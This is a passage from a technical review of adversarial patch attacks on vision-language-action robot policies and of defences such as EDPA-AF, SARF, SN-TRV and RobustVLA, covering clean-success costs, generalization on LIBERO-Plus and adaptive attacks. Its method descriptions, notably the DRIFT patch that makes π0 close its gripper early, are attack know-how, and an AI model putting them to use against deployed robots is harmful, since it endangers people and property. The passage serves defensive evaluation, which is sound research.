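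Results from robust CLIP encoders support the same conclusion. TeCoA and FARE both trained against pixel changes of the same size, but only FARE trained the encoder to match the original's features. LLaVA's accuracy on clean questions fell by 7.6 points with TeCoA and 2.8 with FARE. The methods also differ in other ways, so feature matching may not explain the whole gap.

Feature matching can also limit robustness, and Malik, Naseer and Khan attributed FARE's weak protection under strong attacks to it. A very small drop in ordinary task success can therefore mean either that training avoided the trade-off or that it did not make the policy very robust.

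RobustVLA may be an example of the second possibility. It lost only half a point after training on pixel changes of up to 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' classifier lost about eight points with the same limit. Guo and colleagues did not test the finished policy against optimized pixel changes. If it has little resistance to them, the theory gives no reason to expect a large loss.

Small perturbation sets keep the cost down too. Guo and colleagues varied the largest error that RobustVLA adds to the demonstrated actions:

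| Largest action error in training | Clean success | Average success under action noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary π0) | 96.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.015 | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.03 | 95.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.06 | 93.9% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain came with the smallest errors, which barely reduced clean success. Some of the drop at 0.06 may be due to training variation, since changing one bandit setting had a similar effect.

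Zhang and colleagues found a much sharper limit when they varied the length of the copied encoder update. Doubling the average of the two source updates cut OpenVLA-OFT's clean success from 97.2% to 86.4% on Goal and from 93.2% to 76.8% on Long. Success under attack was also lower than with SN-TRV's shorter update. The longer update damages the encoder for both clean and patched images, so it reduces clean success without improving robustness.

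But the length of an update does not fully explain how much success is lost. OpenVLA-OFT lost nothing on Goal with SN-TRV's update and 4.2 points with the Spatial update, which is about as long. SN-TRV averages the two sources, which may cancel changes that suit only one suite. The plain average is shorter than SN-TRV's update but scored lower on both Goal (94.6%) and Long (90.4%). These small differences are probably noise, because a shorter step in the same direction should do less harm.

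### Familiar tasks hide part of the cost

Most of the small losses were measured on the same tasks used for hardening. EDPA-AF trains the encoder to match its original features on images from the LIBERO demonstrations, and the usual test then places the robot in similar scenes. The training does not directly preserve the encoder's features for images unlike these.

The π0 results are the most direct evidence that the choice of tasks used for hardening matters, because π0 with the Spatial update is π0 hardened on Spatial. That policy lost 6.2 points of clean success on Goal and 10.0 on Long, neither of which was part of its hardening. The version hardened on all four suites lost 1.6 and 2.4 points. Both policies had learned all the tasks from demonstrations, so the difference was in which tasks' images the hardening used.

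A developer who hardens a general policy should therefore include images from every task the policy is expected to do. EDPA-AF needs no demonstrated actions, so recordings from the robot's cameras would be enough, as long as each comes with an instruction for the patch search. A precaution that takes less compute would be to patch only images from a few tasks but match clean features on images from all tasks. None of the studies here tested this.

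Success rates can also hide the errors that worried Lechner and colleagues. LIBERO checks only whether the robot finished in time, so a policy that hesitates, knocks an object or needs a second grasp scores the same as one that works smoothly. Xu, Zhang, Guo and their colleagues report no measure of how the arm moved in clean runs. Comparing completion times and gripper paths would reveal brief errors that the policy recovers from, without requiring extra runs.

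### Clean success on physical robots

The loss on a physical arm is mostly unknown. In the trials of SARF and SN-TRV, Zhang and colleagues measured clean success only for the unhardened policies, which completed 72.0% and 68.0% of runs, respectively. The SARF policy completed 65.0% with the printed patch in view. Unless the patch helped, the policy would have done at least as well without it, so its clean loss was probably no more than about 7 points, give or take 7. The same reasoning gives a limit of 22 points for SN-TRV, which is too loose to be useful.

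In RobustVLA's physical trials, every policy completed all of its clean runs. If each policy had 40 clean runs, as in the disturbed conditions, its true success rate could still be as low as 93%. Harder tasks would have been more informative, because a policy can get worse at an easy task and still complete every run.

Hardening can even improve ordinary task success when the training set is small. ChromaGuard raised SmolVLA's success in normal light by 16 points on the task with a red and a blue ball, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. The result resembles the exception that Tsipras and colleagues found, although ChromaGuard did not use worst-case training. Robot training sets are usually small, which may be another reason VLAs lose less than the older theory suggests.

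### How often an attack must occur to justify the loss

Whether a small loss is acceptable depends on how often the robot will be attacked. Suppose that attacks occur in a fraction $q$ of runs, and that hardening lowers clean success by $c$ points and raises attacked success by $g$. Overall success improves if

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For OpenVLA, EDPA-AF lowered ordinary task success by 1.5 points and raised success under EDPA by 34.2 points, so it improves overall success if attacks occur in more than about 4% of runs. For π0 on Long, the threshold is 12% with SN-TRV and 25% with the Spatial update alone. If the loss were ten times the gain, as in the follow-up by Lechner and colleagues, the threshold would be 91%.

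VLA hardening clearly offers a much better tradeoff than that, but most robots will probably encounter an adversarial patch in far fewer than 4% of their runs. For them, even a 1.5-point loss would lower overall success. The case for hardening then depends on how harmful failures under attack would be, since an attacker can time them to do the most damage. The thresholds also assume fixed patches and would be higher against an attacker who optimizes new ones.

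## Whether hardened policies still handle new views and scenes

Outside the laboratory, a robot will encounter tables, camera positions and tasks that were not in its training data. Generalization here means success under those unfamiliar conditions without an attack. Clean success is measured on familiar tasks and scenes, and attacked success is usually measured on the same ones with an attack added, so a policy can score well on both and still fail when someone moves the camera.

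Adversarial training could help or harm generalization. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) applied it to the feature vectors of models that combine images and text, and found it highly effective at improving generalization. But hardening a VLA means more fine-tuning, often on images from a few tasks. When Zhang and colleagues hardened π0 on images from the Spatial suite alone, it got worse even at other tasks it already knew, so its performance could drop further in scenes it has never encountered.

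### Tests that nearly repeat the training tasks

Standard LIBERO scores would not show such a loss. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score above 90% largely by repeating memorized movements.

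To test this, researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 failed every run once the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4. These are large distances on a table if the units are metres, as is usual in this simulator, but the object was still there to pick up. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

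Adversarial training on LIBERO might even encourage memorization. A patch has less effect on a policy whose actions depend less on the image, and a policy can ignore the image's details and still score almost as well on the standard test. Watanabe and colleagues' augmented SmolVLA had similarly learned to ignore colour, with little effect on its LIBERO scores.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the larger benchmark *LIBERO-Plus*, which Luo and colleagues used to test RoVLA. Its 10,030 test tasks change the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the object layout. The camera can move to twice its usual distance, or up to 75 degrees around the scene.

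The table shows success rates for policies without adversarial training.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Object layout | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 55.8% |
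| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports the π0.5 figures, which show that newer policies can generalize much better. However, a high score on standard LIBERO doesn't guarantee good generalization. In the same comparison, the X-VLA policy completed 98.1% of standard runs but only 23.4% with a moved camera.

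*ΔWAM* also lists a second evaluation of π0, with an average of 69.4% instead of 53.6%, and 61.0% instead of 13.8% under camera changes alone. These gaps are larger than the effect of many defences, so here too a hardened policy needs to be compared with an unhardened baseline evaluated by the same team.

Real scenes usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Let $s_{00}$ be a policy's success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates with either of two changes alone, and $s_{11}$ its rate with both. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction with a covariance, which is negative exactly when

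$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}<\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\times\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

If a policy succeeds 97% of the time normally and 80% of the time with either change alone, the right-hand side predicts 66% with both. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 runs per condition, success with two changes was consistently lower than this rule predicts. A patch in an unfamiliar room also combines two changes, so a defence that works in familiar scenes may do worse there than separate tests of patches and new scenes suggest.

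Training on more varied demonstrations helps with some changes. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. More recently, *ZimaBlue* (2026) reported an average success rate of 92.0% for a policy pretrained on video and then trained on the benchmark's own data.

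Scores like these show that a policy can learn the kinds of change in the benchmark, but handling unfamiliar kinds is harder. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) tested these two abilities separately and found that every policy did worse when the test cameras came from a wider range of positions than the training cameras.

### Random camera positions and paired views

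Camera changes are a useful comparison for adversarial training because simple random variation can make a policy robust to them but considerably reduce its clean success. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 in several ways and tested each version with the usual LIBERO camera and with LIBERO-Plus's shifted cameras. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera and the policy could otherwise rely on the unchanged wrist view.

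| Training | Usual camera | Shifted cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Mixed cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with consistency loss | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Consistency loss on mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Training on mixed cameras raised success with shifted cameras by 58 points but lowered success with the usual camera by 12. This loss is much larger than those EDPA-AF, SARF or RobustVLA caused on familiar tasks, so random variation does not always preserve familiar performance better than adversarial training.

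Paired views avoided this loss. To make each of the 338,575 pairs, the researchers reset the simulator to a moment in a LIBERO demonstration and rendered it from the usual camera and from a randomly shifted one. The two images show the same physical state, so the demonstrated action is correct for both.

The paired data alone brought success with the usual camera to 93.6%, so the consistency loss was not needed to prevent the drop. One likely reason the paired data prevented it is that every pair includes the usual view. The mixed-camera policy was also trained on a different dataset, the public LIBERO-Plus camera data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing.

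The consistency loss mainly helped with shifted cameras, where it added 7.4 points. Let $v_0$ and $v_p$ be the network's outputs for the usual and shifted views, and $u$ the correct flow-matching direction. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big(\|v_0-u\|^2+\|v_p-u\|^2\big)+0.1\,\|v_p-v_0\|^2$$

The first part, the ordinary loss, already penalizes disagreement between the views. Suppose the correct value is 0.40 and the outputs are 0.50 and 0.34. Their mean, 0.42, is off by 0.02, and each output is 0.08 from the mean. The ordinary loss is 0.02² + 0.08² = 0.0068, most of which comes from the disagreement. The added term makes disagreement count about 2.8 times as much (the exact factor depends on how the software averages the two terms).

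The two images in each pair must show the same physical state. When Huang and colleagues applied the consistency loss to images from different moments, success fell sharply with both the usual and the shifted cameras, because the loss trained the policy to respond alike to images that call for different actions.

They also trained on a limited range of camera positions and tested outside it. The consistency loss helped with unfamiliar distances, rotations and positions around the table, but it did worse than paired data alone at an unfamiliar height and lowered success with the usual camera. On a physical robot, the consistency loss raised success at three new camera positions from 53.3% to 74.4%, with 90 runs per method. The two methods did almost equally well at the three positions used in training.

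This experiment chose all its shifted cameras at random. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) instead searched for harmful viewpoints while training image classifiers, and reports that the benefit extended to unfamiliar objects. A similar search may be practical for robots, because a camera's position and direction have only about six parameters. The search would have to exclude views in which the arm blocks the target, because training cannot recover information missing from the image.

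### View collapse in policies with several cameras

*Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?* (Waseda, Kurita and Echizen, September 2026) appears to be the most direct study of whether hardening affects generalization. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence of a failure called view collapse under adversarial training, but they do not define the term or give any results. The study's subtitle suggests that it offers a way to mitigate the problem.

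Policies with several cameras can depend heavily on one of them even without adversarial training. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), blacking out the wrist camera lowered success by an average of 56 points across 49 policies. *MaskVLA* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that VLAs rely too much on the main scene camera, and addresses it by hiding that camera at random during training. Which camera matters more seems to depend on the policy and the task. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in three policies, success was still between 43% and 67%, but it fell almost to zero when they blacked out the wrist camera too.

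Patch tests alone cannot show whether a hardened policy still uses all its cameras. Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT's two cameras separately and together on the Long suite:

| Policy | No patch | Scene camera | Wrist camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.2% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 10.0% |
| EDPA-AF | 92.6% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% |

After hardening, a patch on the wrist camera had almost no effect. The encoder may have learned to resist the patch, or the policy may have stopped relying on that camera, which would produce the same score. EDPA-AF makes the second explanation less likely because it keeps the backbone frozen and trains the encoder to preserve its original features. The risk that the policy learns to ignore a camera seems greater with methods that retrain the whole policy, such as RobustVLA. A simple test would be to black out each camera in turn, before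 and after hardening, and compare how much the success rate falls.

A policy that still uses its wrist camera can also fail when the camera moves. The policies in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* lost 33 points when the target was offset by 10 centimetres in the wrist view. *WARP-VLA* (2026) adds a small module that converts features from a shifted wrist camera into those expected from its usual position. EDPA-AF corrects features from patched images in a similar way, and both methods are limited by the range of images used in training.

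### Merging weights to keep general skills

Any fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage generalization, including fine-tuning with no attacks. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called RETAIN in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. After fine-tuning a policy on a new task, they average its weights with those from before:

$$\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

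With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. This needs no extra training, only a few tests to choose $\alpha$, and the policy runs as fast as before.

Yadav and colleagues taught a version of π0-FAST to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a rack, using about 50 and 100 demonstrations from one room. Other fine-tuning methods, including freezing the language model, reached 70% to 80% in familiar conditions but averaged 30% to 50% with new objects, positions and scenes. Their method, RETAIN, reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and more than 60% on the plates in those new conditions. It also matched the original policy on 44 other tasks.

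The gains were smaller in LIBERO, where the original policy had learned from only 117 scenes. Merging can preserve the original policy's general skills but cannot create new ones. In a separate test, merging worked better when the policy had learned from more data.

These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, and merging may improve generalization but remove much of the policy's protection. Merging averages the hardened encoder with the original, which shrinks the update that made it robust, and SN-TRV's copied updates protected OpenVLA-OFT much less when they were smaller.

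Merging may also help less when only the encoder has changed. In the LIBERO experiments, merging just the language model worked about as well as merging everything, and the best results on one task came from leaving the fine-tuned vision encoder and action expert unmerged. RETAIN is therefore a more natural fit for RobustVLA, which also changes the language model's weights, than for EDPA-AF or SARF.

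### Which hardened policies have faced unfamiliar scenes

No published test appears to measure how EDPA-AF, SARF or SN-TRV affects success in unfamiliar scenes without an attack. The simulated tests of these methods use the standard LIBERO suites. Zhang and colleagues call the Goal and Long suites "held-out", meaning only that they did not contribute to the copied update. The policies had already learned the tasks in those suites from demonstrations.

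The physical trials provide slightly more evidence. Zhang and colleagues varied the object positions and camera viewpoints in their SN-TRV trials, but they tested the hardened policies only with a printed patch in view. The results therefore combine the effects of the patch, the new viewpoints and the hardening.

Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA under a wider range of conditions, including rotated and shifted images. But training seems to have included most of the image disturbances, and rotating an image does not reproduce a new viewpoint, from which objects overlap differently and show different sides.

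RoVLA is the main exception among methods that train on chosen changes. Its modest gain on LIBERO-Plus came mostly from paraphrased instructions, but the result suggests that training on small worst-case changes to the features need not harm generalization. It is little evidence about training on adversarial patches, which alter the encoder's input much more.

Testing a patch defence in the same way would require no new training. A team could run OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus with its original encoder and again with its EDPA-AF encoder. At a success rate near 70%, one run per task with each encoder could detect a difference of about 1.3 points. Repeating both runs with a patch in view would show whether the defence also works in new scenes.

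## Whether the gains survive new and adaptive attacks

A hardened policy can perform well on clean scenes and still fail against an attacker who uses a kind of patch not seen in training or re-optimizes a familiar attack against the hardened policy. Many of the largest gains from hardening were measured against fixed patches of the same kind used in training, which tests neither case.

Testing a policy on a new kind of patch shows how much of the perturbation set its training covered. The set includes every pattern that fits in 5% of the image, whatever loss the attacker used to make it, so a policy trained on true worst cases would resist them all. An adaptive attack tests whether hardening removed a weakness or only moved it. A fixed patch is tuned to the original weights, so even a small change to them can make it less harmful.

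### How a failed search can look like a strong defence

An adaptive test is only as reliable as its search for harmful inputs. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then leaves the image unchanged, and the network appears immune. But a value of 105 becomes 112, so harmful changes still exist and the search has failed to find them.

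In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set. For steps like rounding, the new attack runs the defence as normal but computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This gradient is inexact but usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

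Randomness in a defence can also spoil the gradient, as can a long chain of calculations in which each output becomes the next input. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not appear to have any of these problems. The trained model was 47% accurate under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, about what its developers had reported.

The search for a harmful patch may have failed if a patch made on another model does more harm than one made with the policy's own weights, or if the policy keeps succeeding however large the patch becomes. The second sign is easy to check, because a patch that fills the whole image should make the policy fail nearly every run. But Xu and colleagues enlarged their patches only in tests of undefended policies.

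Developers can miss such failures even when they try to attack their own defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. One reason, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is that researchers tuned the standard attacks and their default settings on older defences, so these attacks may work poorly on a new one.

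### Patches of a kind missing from training

EDPA-AF trains OpenVLA's vision encoder on patches that disturb image features. AGSD patches also draw the policy's attention to themselves. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues' study of copied encoder updates, which measured OpenVLA's success under fixed patches of both kinds. Their SN-TRV method adds the average change from two hardened encoders to a third.

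| Hardening | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EDPA-AF | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| SN-TRV, from EDPA-AF | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SARF | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SN-TRV, from SARF | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

EDPA-AF gave almost no protection against AGSD, although EDPA and AGSD use patches of the same size. EDPA-AF's training evidently covered only part of the perturbation set. The copied updates had the same gap because SN-TRV changes an update's length and where it goes, but not which perturbations the source encoders learned to resist.

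The EDPA-AF figures under AGSD match those in the paper that introduced SARF, so they are probably the same measurement published twice. The SARF figures under AGSD may also come from that paper, in which case the patches were adaptive. But the results for the copied updates are new, and they agree with the EDPA-AF figures.

SARF did well against both attacks, but EDPA was hardly a new kind of attack for it. AGSD optimizes for both of EDPA's objectives and also for attracting attention, so training on AGSD patches already exposes a policy to most of what makes an EDPA patch harmful. An attack that targets neither features nor attention would be a harder test. UADA, which targets the action directly, comes closest. SARF averaged 73.2% under UADA, but apparently only with fixed patches.

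Outside robotics, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that adversarial training still works in practice against the attacks it covers, but does not carry over to other threat models and scales poorly to large networks. The EDPA-AF result is worse, since the protection did not carry over even to another patch of the same size.

### Patches optimized again after hardening

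Zhang and colleagues also ran the most informative adaptive test of EDPA-AF. They made new EDPA patches against each hardened version of OpenVLA-OFT, using 50,000 optimization steps for each. They optimized the patches for the scene camera and the wrist camera separately, then used both at once.

| Hardening | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
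| Spatial update alone | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average of two updates | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| EDPA-AF | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

Hardening still helped a great deal. EDPA-AF kept 85% of its gain over the undefended policy on Goal and 45% on Long, while SN-TRV kept 81% and 53%. With 500 runs for each, SN-TRV's small lead over EDPA-AF on Long could easily be due to chance.

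An attacker could probably do more damage by optimizing the two patches together, so that each exploits what the other leaves intact. Using a loss based on the robot's actions might also expose weaknesses that a loss based on image features misses.

The gains from adversarial training can shrink far more than this. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch attack on models that interpret infrared images. The attack worked 94% of the time on the original model and 15% after adversarial training. When the researchers re-optimized the patch against the hardened model, it worked 78% of the time, so only about a fifth of the gain was left.

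SARF, by contrast, held up unusually well. With AGSD patches optimized against the hardened encoder, OpenVLA's average success was 71.4%, compared with 75.4% with a patch of random noise. SARF may be that effective, but the results would look the same if the search for a patch had got stuck. The attack also used the same loss as before, and SARF trains the encoder to resist much of what that loss rewards. Optimizing UADA patches against the SARF encoder would help show which explanation is right.

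### Why long tasks lose the most

As with fixed patches, the longer tasks in Long explain only part of the difference. Under adaptive patches, OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA-AF kept 89% of its clean success on Goal. If tasks in Long took twice as many steps as those in Goal and the patch added the same risk at every step, the policy would keep about 0.89², or 79%, of its clean success on Long, but it kept 47%.

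The risk at each step must therefore be higher on Long. One likely reason is that a slightly misplaced object leaves the policy in a position that few demonstrations contain, which makes the next stage harder. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that SARF succeeds less often on Long because small remaining errors in attention add up over the run.

A defence tested only on short tasks can therefore seem much more complete than it is. EDPA-AF lost 11 points on Goal and 41 on Long after the switch to adaptive patches.

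### DRIFT and the robustness of flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies such as π0 had withstood patches better than OpenVLA even without hardening. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) argue that this robustness is "largely illusory" because earlier attacks did not account for how these policies generate actions.

DRIFT looks for the patch $\delta$ that most changes the network's output $v_\theta$ at the first of π0's ten steps from random noise $\epsilon$ to a chunk of actions:

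$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(\epsilon,\ o\oplus\delta)-v_\theta(\epsilon,\ o)\big\|^2$$

Here $o$ is the clean observation and $o\oplus\delta$ is the same observation with the patch pasted over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The patch is the same for every task. Tae and Lee optimized it on images from the Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites, with 100 runs per suite and three random seeds. The table converts their results to average success rates.

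| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UADA | EDPA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95.0% | 91.6% | 82.7% | 71.2% | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | 97.3% | 91.0% | 67.6% | 95.8% | 0.7% |

The DRIFT patch covered only 2% of the wrist image for π0 and 8% for π0.5. In all five traced runs with the patch in view, π0 closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, although it normally closed it at about step 46. The arm then moved around with the gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

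The patch was weaker when the search targeted several of the ten steps instead of only the first. π0's success rate was 0.2% when the search targeted the first step, 21.6% for the first three and 19.4% for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. A pixel change that disturbs the first step may reduce the disturbance at the last one, so the combined gradient partly cancels. When they tested this explanation by removing the conflicting parts of the gradients, the three-step and five-step attacks made π0 fail every task it could normally do.

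They also propose that an error in the first step grows over the remaining nine. When they showed the policy the patch at an early step and a clean image afterwards, the error shrank at first and then grew about threefold. But in a real attack, the patch stays in the image for all ten steps and may corrupt the later outputs directly, so growth of the early error is probably not the whole cause.

The comparison with older attacks somewhat exaggerates DRIFT's lead. Tae and Lee gave every attack 500 optimization steps and patched only the wrist camera, while Xu and colleagues used 50,000 steps for EDPA and patched both cameras. But π0 still averaged 53.9% in those tests, and 37.5% under AGSD, so DRIFT is clearly more harmful than either attack.

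The UADA search also seems to have usually failed to find a working patch against π0.5. On the Object suite, the patches broke 33.0% of the tasks that π0.5 could normally do, with a standard deviation of 47.4 points over the three seeds. One patch that broke every task and two that broke none would give almost exactly those figures. An attacker would keep the patch that worked, so the average over seeds makes π0.5 look safer than it was.

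Other evidence also suggests that π0's robustness depends heavily on the attack. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, π0 averaged 81.5% under EDPA patches but about 21% under VLA-Hijack, an attack that suppresses the image features of the robot's own arm.

However, "illusory" is too strong a word for the robustness that Guo and colleagues measured, because they tested random disturbances rather than optimized patches. π0 fails against an attacker who has its weights, but it tolerates accidental changes well and still completed 91.6% of its runs with a random patch.

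Attacks are much more effective when the attacker has access to the model's weights. A DRIFT patch made on π0 broke only 8.9% of the tasks that π0.5 could normally do, even at the larger size. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) similarly reports that patches made on other models were about as harmless to π0.5 as random ones, partly because π0.5 generates actions step by step. That protection fails once the attacker can compute gradients through the steps. Anyone can download the π0 and π0.5 models that DRIFT defeated, so a company that uses released weights unchanged should assume an attacker has them.

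No published test of DRIFT covers an adversarially trained VLA. EDPA-AF protected π0 well, but only against fixed EDPA patches, to which π0 was already fairly resistant. DRIFT would also fail if the hardened encoder produced clean features for every patch, but the AGSD results on OpenVLA give little reason to expect that it would. DRIFT was tested only in simulation, with the patch always in the same place in the image, so its effect on a physical robot is also unknown.

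Tae and Lee compressed each camera image as a JPEG before passing it to π0. At medium compression, π0 kept 98% of its clean success rate against the original patch, but only about 71% against a patch optimized with the compression included.

### Two results for the same defence

Xu and colleagues report 26.1% for EDPA-AF on OpenVLA's Goal suite under EDPA, while Zhang and colleagues report 60.4%. These two published results are about 14 standard errors apart.

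A difference in how the two teams trained the hardened encoder seems a more likely cause of the gap than weaker test patches. On Goal and Long, the teams' results for undefended OpenVLA-OFT and π0 agree to within about six points, so the later patches were probably not much weaker in general. These two policies allow a comparison of patch strength because they still complete some runs under attack, while undefended OpenVLA fails every run under both weak and strong EDPA patches.

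The two figures may also come from different kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues don't state whether they optimized their test patches against the original encoder or the hardened one. If they used the hardened one, 26.1% is an adaptive result and 60.4% is a fixed one, so the two need not conflict. The gap would not be surprising, since adaptive patches roughly halved OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long. But Xu and colleagues don't describe a new round of patches, so a fixed attack seems more likely.

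Xu and colleagues have released their code, so someone could test one hardened encoder against both fixed and adaptive patches, which would probably settle the question. Until then, a claim that a new defence beats EDPA-AF on OpenVLA means little unless the same team tested both defences.

### What a convincing test would include

So far, the developers of each defence have run most of the adaptive tests themselves, usually with one attack loss. Zhang and colleagues re-optimized only EDPA against EDPA-AF and the copied updates, and only AGSD against SARF. They list adaptive attacks by other teams as future work. Developers know their own defence best, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack once it has failed. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which shows how much developers' own tests can miss.

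A better test would optimize several attacks against the hardened policy, including at least one that targets image features, one that targets attention and one that targets the action. For π0 and similar policies, the attacks should include DRIFT. At least one attack should be a type that the defence did not train on. If the robot has two cameras, the attack should optimize both patches together.

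Each attack also needs several random starts, and the main result should be the policy's success under the most harmful patch. If one search in three succeeds, as UADA's seem to have done on π0.5, three searches have a 70% chance of finding a harmful patch and ten have a 98% chance. The final evaluation should use new runs, so that luck in the earlier ones doesn't exaggerate the chosen patch's harm. Repeating the search is practical for some attacks, since a DRIFT patch takes 500 steps on one consumer graphics card.

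If the defence adds a component, the attack has to target that component too. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* tests its run-time detector this way, adding the detector's score to the UADA loss and trying a range of weights. Patches that evaded the detector did little more harm than random noise, and harmful patches triggered it. The range of weights makes this a good test, but it covered only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite and one underlying attack.

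Tests should also vary the strength of the attack, because protection can disappear suddenly. Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel in the patch could depart from grey. With a limit of 5% of the brightness range, the patch made π0 fail at most 8.2% of the tasks it could normally do, but with a limit of 10% it made π0 fail 97%. Testing only at the lower limit would have made π0 look safe. Increasing the strength until the policy fails also confirms that the search for attacks works.

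The results should report success separately for each suite with no patch, random noise, fixed patches and adaptive patches. In tests on a physical robot, the team should print a new patch for each hardened policy. Publishing the hardened weights and the patches would let other teams check the results and try attacks that the developers did not think of.

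## Cleaning the image at run time and certified defences

A developer can also defend a policy without changing its weights. Run-time cleaning alters the camera image before the policy uses it, usually by masking or repainting a suspicious or irrelevant region. A certified defence runs the policy on many partly masked copies of the image and uses the results to prove a limit on how much a patch can change the robot's action. Neither needs the 50,000 training steps that EDPA-AF takes for each policy, but both take extra time whenever the robot acts.

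The simplest cleaning methods process the whole image in the same way. JPEG compression weakened DRIFT but barely helped against the patches that Wang and colleagues made from the first 30 frames of a run. OpenVLA's average success rate under those patches was 19.0% without cleaning, 20.8% with compression and 19.8% with blurring. Stronger methods therefore try to find the patch first.

### BYOVLA: painting out distractions

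Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA") to deal with ordinary clutter. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, lists the objects that don't matter for the task, and a second model outlines them in the image. BYOVLA then blurs each object in turn and checks how much the policy's planned movement changes. If the movement changes by more than 2 millimetres, a third model paints the object out.

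The check matters because unnecessary repainting can hurt performance. On Octo, a small robot policy, painting out every irrelevant object failed to restore normal performance, probably because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and the heavily edited images were too different from them. Painting out only the objects that affected its movements restored the usual 67% success rate. On OpenVLA, clutter lowered success from 100% to about 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 percentage points, with 15 trials per condition.

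Guo and colleagues later compared BYOVLA with their own training method, RobustVLA, on π0:

| Test | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4% | about 59% | 93.8% |
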